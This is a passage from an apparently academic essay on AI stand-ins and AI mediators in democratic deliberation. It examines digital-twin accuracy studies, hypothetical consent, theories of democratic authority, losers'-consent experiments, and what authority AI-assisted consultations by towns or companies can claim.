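Mazeika and colleagues (2025) also dropped the human deliberations. In *Utility Engineering*, they trained a model towards the output of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, a language model played six citizens, each with an age, job, income and other details from US census data and a randomly assigned political party. Each citizen chose between two outcomes, and the share of votes became the training target for a smaller model. After training, the smaller model agreed with the simulated majority on 90.6% of new questions, up from 73.2%.

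This shows that one model can learn to copy another's role-play. The simulated citizens never discussed anything, and the researchers did not compare their votes with those of real people. The instructions also told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones, so the researchers supplied some of the assembly's politics. Six votes is also a very small sample. If 60% of the simulated public favoured an outcome, a majority of six random members would vote for it only 54% of the time.

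Simulated people may also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues had agents representing simulated people write policy statements together, all 1,000 deliberations ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. The researchers had the agents divide a budget instead, to get some lasting disagreement.

### How well models predict individuals

A digital twin is a model of a specific person, built from a large amount of information about her. Researchers often compare a twin's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers, because a twin can't be expected to match a person better than she matches herself. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known results. In 2024, twins built from interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers 86% as well as the people did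 themselves. The twins in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions, were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers.

Much of the twins' accuracy comes from easy guesses, even though those ratios make twins sound almost as good as asking people. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the same dataset to take part in 19 new studies and compared their answers on 164 outcomes with their twins' answers. They measured accuracy as 1 minus the average error, with error expressed as a share of the scale's range, so missing by one point on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

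| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None (language model) | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Random answers score 0.629. If random answers scored about the same in the earlier study, the twins there closed only about half of the gap between random guessing and people's own consistency. In the new studies, twins given hundreds of a person's answers were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts. The personal answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher or lower than others, but it remained weak and was even lower on political questions.

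Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. A vote by twins would therefore tend to misrepresent poorer residents and those with strong political views most, and a larger sample would not fix this.

Newer models have not clearly solved the problem. Peng and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but an older model, GPT-4.1, did best overall. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that newer models and richer personal information improved some measures without reliably reducing the number of people researchers needed to survey. They explain that twins could match the public's average and spread of opinion even if someone shuffled the answers among them. That might be enough for a poll, but a stand-in that votes in one resident's name needs to match that resident's own views.

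### Checking a prediction of a view nobody has formed

Researchers can check a prediction of someone's first answer by asking her. But if she has never thought carefully about the question, she has no considered view yet. To check a prediction of that view, researchers have to record the prediction, have her deliberate, and then ask what she thinks.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, came close to this with South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two unfinished nuclear reactors. For each of six models, they built 498 stand-ins from the survey records of real respondents, giving each the respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The stand-ins read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the share who wanted to resume construction, among those who took a side:

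| | Before information | After information | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0% | 59.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5% | 63.3% | 45.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0% | 61.4% | 43.0% |
| Range across all six models | 28.7–89.0% | 34.0–63.3% | 30.6–49.1% |

All six models produced a final majority against resuming construction, although each gave the correct real-world result when the researchers asked for it directly. The debate itself seems to have mattered little, since preventing the stand-ins from seeing one another's messages changed the final shares by nine points at most. But each stand-in was based on only five facts about its person, and the simulated debate was much less substantial than the real three-day session, so stand-ins based on long interviews might do better.

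The real panel's total hardly moved during those three days, so a prediction of no change would have been off by only 0.1 points. A good test needs questions on which people change their minds, and it needs to track each person's answers. Jang and colleagues could compare only totals because the organisers had not released individual answers from the later surveys.

A correct prediction of the total can hide many errors about individuals. Suppose 50 of 100 residents support votes at 16. After deliberation, 20 opponents have become supporters and 10 supporters have become opponents, so 60 are in favour. The stand-ins also predict 20 changes in one direction and 10 in the other, but only 12 of those 30 predictions are about people who changed. They get the total right but misrepresent 36 residents, 18 who didn't change as predicted and 18 whose changes were missed. Predicting that nobody would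 change would have misrepresented only 30.

To test the stand-ins properly, the town could seal their predictions and then invite a random sample of residents to deliberate. Residents who saw the predictions first might shift toward them, as the choice blindness experiments suggest. The researchers should compare the stand-ins with simple rules, such as repeating each person's first answer or guessing from demographics. They should also choose a question that arose after the model was trained, so that the result can't have been in its training data.

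If the stand-ins did well, the town would know that they can predict what residents think after this particular deliberation, with its materials and facilitators. If the participants were chosen at random, the town could cautiously extend that result to residents who weren't invited. It would not know whether the stand-ins could handle a new topic, where different facts and arguments matter. Nor would it know what the same residents would have thought if they had heard the arguments in another order or deliberated under ideal conditions.

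It would also be hard to say how accurate a good prediction should be. Researchers can measure how consistent someone's initial answers are by asking her twice, but they can't repeat her first deliberation on a question. If they ask her again a month later, any difference may come from forgetting or from new information.

An AI stand-in for a person can mispredict their first answer by giving the one they would reach on reflection. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins tended to answer factual questions more accurately than their human counterparts. This makes the twins poor predictors of what people say in a survey, but their answers might be closer to what people would say once informed. Nobody can tell whether they are without informing those people and asking them.

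### Would a perfect prediction count as agreement?

*One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes that every citizen have an AI agent that reads each proposed law and votes on it according to the citizen's preferences. Suppose the agent could also predict perfectly what the citizen would think on reflection. A citizen opposes letting 16-year-olds vote but has never heard the case for it. Her agent votes in favour because it predicts that a weekend of discussion would change her mind.

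Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls applies to predictions of people's considered views. Rawls had argued for principles of justice partly by claiming that people would agree to them under fair conditions. Dworkin replied in 1973 that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, doesn't have to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. This example differs from a considered view, which is supposed to be well informed. But even if the owner would have agreed to a fair price after careful thought, a buyer can't take the painting and leave the money without asking him.

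By the same reasoning, the town can't tell the resident that she agreed to the change. It can tell her which arguments would have persuaded her, and they may be good reasons for the change. But then the case for the change depends on those arguments, and the town could show them to her.

In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), David Enoch defends a limited role for hypothetical consent. He separates two things people value about autonomy. One is sovereignty, or having the final say over one's own affairs, which requires actual consent. The other is living in line with one's deep commitments, for which hypothetical consent can matter. Suppose a resident who has campaigned for twenty years to lower the voting age to 16 is unconscious on the day of the vote. A stand-in that votes for the change acts in line with one of her deep commitments, although she never gave it permission.

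Enoch's argument gives much less support to the stand-in that votes against its owner's present opinion. Few people are deeply committed to a particular voting age, and the more a prediction depends on the owner changing her mind, the less it reflects commitments she already has. She may be deeply committed to following good arguments, but then she would presumably want to hear them, and she is awake and can be asked.

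Part of Dworkin's objection does not apply to Habermolt, because its users actually agreed to have a stand-in. But they did not agree to each opinion it writes, just as voters do not approve each speech by their member of parliament. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that such consent may not be informed, since people can't follow how a model turns their words into preferences. In *Can LLMs advance democratic values?*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) object to automating parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. Even a perfect prediction would not answer that objection, because the person would still have taken no part.

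These arguments are strongest when the town could ask people but chooses not to. Most of the questions in Leike's plan would never reach the public anyway, because a company has to settle thousands of small points about how its chatbot answers. For those questions, a simulated panel only has to do better than the company's own guess, and real panels could check a sample of them to see whether it does.

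## What authority should the results have?

A simulated panel might help a company choose between two chatbot answers. But a town that changes its voting age expects every resident to go along with the change, including those who argued against it. The town is claiming that the result has authority, meaning that people should follow it even if they think it is mistaken. Approval from the people who deliberated doesn't establish that authority, however carefully they thought.

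### Wollheim's machine

In 1962 the British philosopher Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about people who believe in democracy. He imagined a machine that takes in everyone's choices and returns the most democratic result. A resident who thinks her town should lower the voting age to 16 might enter that choice, and the machine might return "keep 18". As a democrat, she believes the town should do what the machine returns. She now seems to believe both that the town should lower the age and that it should keep it at 18.

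Wollheim rejected two simple solutions to the puzzle. One is that she wanted votes at 16 only if most people agreed, but if everyone's choice were conditional like this, the machine would have nothing to count. The other is that she accepts "keep 18" only because fighting it would be unwise. That is true of some losers, but others think they have a moral duty to accept a fair vote, and the puzzle remains for them.

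Wollheim's own answer is to distinguish direct principles, which judge a policy by its own qualities, such as whether it treats young taxpayers fairly, from oblique principles, which judge it by its origin, such as having been chosen by most voters. The resident can hold that a voting age of 16 is right under a direct principle and that keeping it at 18 is right under an oblique one. Wollheim thought these judgments were compatible even though the town can't act on both. He left open how much a policy's origin should count when the policy is bad, which a theory of authority has to answer.

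Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments rated their agreement with statements, but high ratings are weak evidence that a statement has authority. A resident could agree with every word of a stranger's leaflet and have no duty to follow it, and she could detest the result of a referendum and still think officials must carry it out. It would be more useful to ask the people who lost whether they accept the result's authority, though their answers would not show whether they ought to accept it.

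### Fairness, good decisions and reasons

One common answer is that people should accept a result because the procedure treated them as equals. In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Christiano adds that people must be able to see that it did. An ordinary vote does well by both standards, since each person fills in one ballot and anyone can understand the count. To match it, an AI mediator would need to predict everyone's views about equally well, and people would need some way to check this.

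David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that fairness alone can't give a decision authority, because a coin toss is fair too. He compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict people have a duty to respect even when it is mistaken, partly because juries tend to do better than chance. But he denies that people are entitled to rule because they know best. He thinks every reasonable point of view must be able to accept the claim that a procedure tends to reach good decisions. By that standard, a council couldn't defend a decision just by saying that a very capable model recommended it, because some residents could reasonably doubt the model's moral judgment.

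In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that large, inclusive groups can make better decisions than small groups of experts, because their members look at a problem in different ways and catch different mistakes. She also relies on Condorcet's jury theorem, a result about majority voting. Suppose 101 residents vote on whether the council can afford lessons on government, and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time. But if they all take their answer from one AI assistant that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time, however many residents vote.

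So this second ground requires organisers to protect the variety of views people bring, and it requires evidence that the process gets things right, which agreement ratings don't provide. The town could include some questions whose answers will later be known, such as how much the lessons will cost, and compare groups that used the AI system with groups that didn't. Success on those questions would support the group's factual judgments more than its view of how much a young taxpayer's complaint matters.

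A third tradition holds that a result has authority only if people can justify it to those who must live under it. In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), Habermas argues that a norm is valid if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discussion. Cristina Lafont, a philosopher who develops his approach, puts more weight on actual citizens, who she argues must be able to demand reasons for a law and challenge it when the reasons are bad.

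A language model can easily produce reasons, but it is much less clear whether it can answer for them. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that chatbots are not proper communicative agents in Habermas's sense, because they adapt to what users write but don't reflect on their own norms and change course accordingly. Whether or not this is right, a person, such as a councillor, has to be responsible for replying when a resident objects to the reasons in a group statement, and for changing the decision if the objection is good. The model can still draft the reply.

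### Citizens who were not in the room

Lafont's best-known objection, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), concerns citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls but applies equally to AI-assisted versions. Suppose 100 randomly chosen residents start out evenly divided on whether the voting age should be 16, like the rest of the town. After a weekend of deliberation, 70 are in favour. The council then tells a resident who stayed at home and opposes the change that people like her have now thought about it properly and support it.

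But the participants were like her only before the weekend. By the end, they had heard arguments she hasn't, and that is why their opinion is supposed to count for more than hers. She can't tell whether she would have changed her mind or remained among the 30. If the council acts on the result anyway, it asks her to defer blindly to people she didn't choose and can't remove. Lafont doesn't deny that the participants may have reached the better view, but she argues that their reasoning does not become other citizens' reasoning until those citizens have had a chance to go through it themselves.

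One reply, based on Fishkin's idea of a microcosm, is that a random sample deliberating under good conditions provides the best available evidence of what the whole town would conclude. That may be true, but evidence that a resident would accept a conclusion doesn't mean she has accepted it, as the argument about hypothetical consent showed. A stronger reply is that citizens already defer to parliaments, courts and juries whose debates they never followed. But the resident can vote against her member of parliament, and a defendant can appeal. The resident has no comparable way to hold 100 randomly chosen neighbours to account.

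A different reply is that AI could let the entire town take part, so nobody would have to defer to a minority who had done the thinking. This would meet much of Lafont's objection, provided that people did take part. If 5% of residents wrote a considered opinion and the rest ignored the invitation, the town would again be deferring to a minority, this time one that wasn't randomly selected. Revel and Pénigaud report that typically only 8 to 13% of people invited to a citizens' assembly accept. An online process takes less time, but most people still might not want to use it.

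Lafont thinks small deliberative groups are useful for challenging a settled majority, warning the public when policy no longer matches considered opinion, and raising issues before anyone else is paying attention. In each case, the group gives other citizens something to argue about. The 70 residents could publish the arguments that persuaded them and the facts that surprised them, so the resident who stayed at home could judge for herself.

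### Objections to AI mediation

Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can help people deliberate but worries about a machine that generates consensus. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, he thinks optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in communicating with one another. Designing a system to always search for the wording most people will accept fixes the purpose of the discussion in advance.

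A defender can fairly answer that, as Revel and Pénigaud point out, the Habermas Machine's designers could prompt it to describe areas of disagreement instead. But a new prompt would not be enough. The preference model would still pick the drafts that people were likely to rank highly, and a frank description of a disagreement might rank below a pleasant compromise. The designers would also need to choose drafts for accuracy, or stop selecting among competing drafts.

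Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that the system leaves people only two jobs, producing opinions and rating texts. In a related piece in Communications of the ACM, *Computation and Deliberation*, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that much of the democratic work happens through friction between people, since an angry or hurt reply can show what someone cares about.

Both are right that writing to a mediator is a poor substitute for a good citizens' assembly. But in most public consultations, residents fill in a form without any of them meeting, and an official skims the replies. A mediator that returns a draft and invites criticism gives people more to do than that. Whether the objection succeeds depends on what the AI system would replace.

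Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decision-making. They say fair and transparent procedures are a practical necessity where people have unequal power and deep moral disagreements, and a model's estimate of what people want should not replace those procedures. But they think the models could strengthen the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold their leaders to account.

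The line between informal and formal uses is hard to draw in practice. When a government asks for comments on a proposed law and a model summarises 40,000 replies, the replies come from the informal side but the summary goes straight to the official who decides. Lazar and Manuali acknowledge that civil servants who do this work by hand also lose information and introduce bias. Whether a model or civil servants should write the summary depends on which makes fewer serious mistakes and whether anyone can catch them, which a general rule against using models in formal processes wouldn't settle.

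Another worry is that people will lose civic skills if machines do the work for them. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* compares these skills to muscles that weaken without use. It lists seven: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation. It borrows a test from the complexity scientist David Krakauer, which is removing the tool and seeing whether people can still do the task. If they can't, the tool has replaced their ability. People who learn arithmetic on an abacus can still do sums without it, so the abacus has strengthened theirs.

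By this test, software that transcribes or translates a meeting does little harm, because taking minutes doesn't make people better citizens. A first summary that participants then check takes away some of their practice but may be worth it. A system that works out what everyone's views add up to takes over the task that made the exercise a deliberation. DemocracyNext admits that the evidence on lost skills is not yet established, and thinks well-designed tools could build skills. Most people have also never been to a citizens' assembly, so an AI-assisted discussion might give them more practice than they get now.

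Krakauer's test would be easy to run. Researchers could randomly assign groups to an AI mediator or a human facilitator for several sessions, then have every group discuss a new topic without help. If the groups that had used the AI mediator gave fewer reasons or ignored more objections, that would be some evidence for the worry.

### A compass for the public

Revel and Pénigaud accept much of this criticism but still see a use for the technology. They start from the view that a people has no single will to measure. A society can instead have "reasonable representations" of its opinions. These representations respond to what people think and help them understand one another, though they can be wrong.

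They judge such representations by two criteria. The mirror criterion is that the public should be able to recognise itself in the result, and individuals should feel seen. The reflective criterion is that people should have considered their own aims alongside other people's conflicting values before anyone reports their views. They classify ordinary opinion polls and Polis as meeting only the mirror criterion, and deliberative polls and the Habermas Machine as meeting both. They propose an AI Reflector, which would question people about their opinions and then write a synthesis that includes disagreements as well as common ground.

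Even a result that met both criteria would not bind anyone. Revel and Pénigaud compare it to a compass, which shows directions without fixing the route. To explain why, they use Isaac Asimov's 1955 story *Franchise*, in which a computer called Multivac briefly interviews one "voter of the year" and then decides who will govern. Suppose Multivac were more accurate than an election. They give three reasons to keep voting anyway:

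- People can see how a vote works, and see that everyone else can see it. They can't give informed consent to a process they don't understand.
- Nobody can hold a language model responsible. An official can lose her job for misapplying a principle, while a model will offer a plausible justification for nearly any answer.
- People would find it hard to challenge a system they believed to be wiser than they are, so they would end up deferring to it blindly.

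The appeal to transparency can't rest on voters understanding the method, since few could explain the Schulze method and many couldn't explain how their own country allocates seats. Voters are protected because rival parties can recount the ballots and would protest if the totals were wrong. A simulated election offers no such protection unless participants can check the ballots the model cast for them. The transparency argument also doesn't apply to a human vote on a text that a model drafted, as long as voters can reject the text. The model may have influenced which text they saw, but people can count that vote like any other.

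Even advisory results can mislead people who trust them. Revel and Pénigaud warn that leaders might use the results of AI-assisted deliberation to justify decisions they have already made. Advisory results make this easy, because a council can praise them when convenient and ignore them otherwise.

### Do the losers accept the result?

Political scientists call the losing side's willingness to accept a decision as legitimate "losers' consent". *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system could increase this willingness. The researchers recruited 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong priority for domestic over foreign applicants.

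The experiment had four groups of 42 to 48 people, which differed in whether participants first had a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI system about their lives and opinions, and whether they then explored a map of people who had been interviewed. The map placed each interviewee by how much a model predicted they would support the proposal, and participants could listen to recordings of interviewees describing relevant experiences. Every participant then saw a decision that went against them.

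The table gives the effects of the map among people who had not had the interview, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the map | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understood how the decision came about | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trusted the process | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willing to comply | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Felt heard | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Changed support for the policies | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The effect on trust was large. People's policy views did not detectably change, so the map seems to have affected how they saw the decision rather than whether they agreed with it, much as Wollheim's distinction would suggest. The effect on willingness to comply, the measure closest to authority, was about half as large and fell just short of statistical significance.

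The map raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by an estimated 0.18 (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that interviewees felt more invested in the process and so reacted worse when they lost. If so, a town that asks residents for more of their time may also make it harder for them to accept losing. However, the interview itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who never saw the map.

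The comparison probably overstates the map's benefit. People without it saw little more than a bare result, and the researchers acknowledge that the group with neither the interview nor the map may have had an artificially poor experience. A page of written reasons might have helped nearly as much. In follow-up interviews, one participant complained that "the majority of people supported this" was not a reason. The decisions were also simulated, so nobody had to comply with them. Researchers could test compliance by giving each participant £10, letting the group choose a charity to receive the money, and counting how many of those who preferred a different charity withhold their share.

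More seriously, the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance. They chose which profiles each person saw so that the map would match a decision against her. They had good reason to, since this let them study losing under similar conditions, but it means the map raised trust in a result that no vote had produced. The same display could make a rigged consultation look fair. Losers' consent is therefore worth having only if the losers can find out whether the process was fair.

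### Tracing and contesting a statement

Fulay and colleagues let participants dispute their predicted position on the map. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes much stronger rights, including the clause-by-clause tracing that could help people catch misstatements of their views. In its example, 200 people discuss urban transport, and 12 want better access for disabled passengers. The draft mentions "inclusive design", but one of the 12 objects that their main point was wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The system offers three new wordings, she picks one, and a log records the change.

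Each participant could normally make three such challenges per round, and people from small groups could make somewhat more. If 20% of active participants objected to the statement, the group would have to reconsider it. Human facilitators could also veto any output, giving their reasons in writing. At the end, a random subset of participants would review the text before everyone voted on it.

These rights would make it much harder for a mediator to misrepresent people unnoticed. But 40 of the 200 participants must object before the group has to reconsider, so the 12 in favor of disabled access could correct the wording but couldn't force the others to think again. That threshold seems about right for a statement of the group's opinion, but it is too high if the result might take away someone's rights.

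Tracing can also miss views that many people share. If 30 people made the same point, removing any one person's contribution and rewriting the statement changes nothing, so a view that strongly shaped the text could appear to have come from nobody. Removing similar contributions together would help. Detailed tracing can expose who said what, which might make people less frank about a sensitive subject.

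The scheme also protects only participants. To protect Lafont's resident who stayed at home, the town would have to publish the reasons and the unresolved objections, and let her submit her own challenge before the council acts.

### Informing, setting an agenda, recommending and binding

How much authority a result needs depends on what the town does with it:

| Use | What the council does | What the result needs |
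|---|---|---|
| Informing | Reads it alongside other evidence | An accurate account, including disagreements and who is missing |
| Setting an agenda | Debates the topics it names | A way for anyone to add a topic |
| Recommending | Accepts it or explains publicly why not | Reasons, and participants' approval of the final text |
| Binding | Carries it out | A vote open to everyone affected, or their prior consent |

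A result used only to inform decisions needs hardly any authority, because nobody has to obey a summary. It mainly has to be accurate, which an official can check by comparing it with a sample of the original opinions.

Using the results to set an agenda commits nobody to a particular policy, but whoever controls the agenda can keep a question from coming up. Lazar and Manuali describe the Recursive Public project, which built on vTaiwan. Participants submitted and voted on statements through Polis, language models summarised the discussion, and the result was a list of priorities for AI policy. The participants then discussed one priority in depth and produced guidelines on it. Palomo Hernández notes that in the Habermas Machine experiments, a language model generated the candidate questions from a small set of examples, and the designers then removed those likely to provoke extreme or offensive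 comments. That was sensible for an experiment, but a town that did the same might never discuss the subject that makes its residents angriest.

A recommendation is a stronger claim, because it is about what the council should do. Lazar and Manuali describe a project on the Remesh platform in which a model drafted policies from the statements that caused the least disagreement. Experts then refined the drafts, and members of the public voted on them. The experts' changes are a reason to ask participants about the final wording, since a small change can alter what a policy does. A council that receives such a recommendation should have to publish its reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Residents who took no part can then challenge those reasons, and the council can't quietly pick the results it likes.

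A binding result needs support from outside the deliberation. The town could put the mediator's draft to a referendum, with keeping 18 as one of the options and time for both sides to campaign. If the draft won, its authority would come from the referendum, and the deliberation would have supplied a better option to vote on. Binding use is also reasonable when everyone affected has agreed to it beforehand and can easily leave. Five members of a gardening club could agree to let the Habermas Machine's statement settle where to put their new shed. Town residents, by contrast, can't easily leave and never agreed to let the machine decide.

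### When a company sets an AI system's values

Unlike a town government, an AI company is not elected, and it can already decide how its models behave, within the law. Public input therefore doesn't compete with a vote. If the company would otherwise decide alone, even a modest consultation can improve the decision, so it can be worth doing without the authority of a referendum.

Problems begin when the company presents the result as a public mandate. Lazar and Manuali set the question of motive aside, but mention critics who call such projects "democracy-washing". Palomo Hernández suspects that research like the Habermas Machine also serves as marketing, because people who see AI as good for democracy may demand less regulation of it. Whatever the motive, the company usually chooses the questions, the participants and the method, and decides what to do with the answers. In Habermas's account,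 public discussion influences institutions that have to justify their decisions to citizens, who can vote governments out. The public can't remove a company's internal reviewers, even if they are conscientious.

Customers have some influence because they can leave, but they may have only a few similar products to choose from. Many of the people affected are not customers. A teenager whose school uses the model, for example, never chose it. A sample from one country, as in Collective Constitutional AI, also cannot represent users in other countries.

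The company could still make itself answerable to the public by promising in advance to adopt every proposal that passes a stated threshold, unless it publishes a specific reason for refusing. Refusal would be right if, for instance, a popular rule would break the law or put children at risk. The company could then show participants the reason and ask them again, which OpenAI's consultation did not do. An outside body should check that the company kept its promise, since participants can't see how a model was trained. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* takes the stricter view that nobody should deploy such a system where participants lack genuine influence over the outcome. A company that only wants to know what people think can run a survey and describe it as one.
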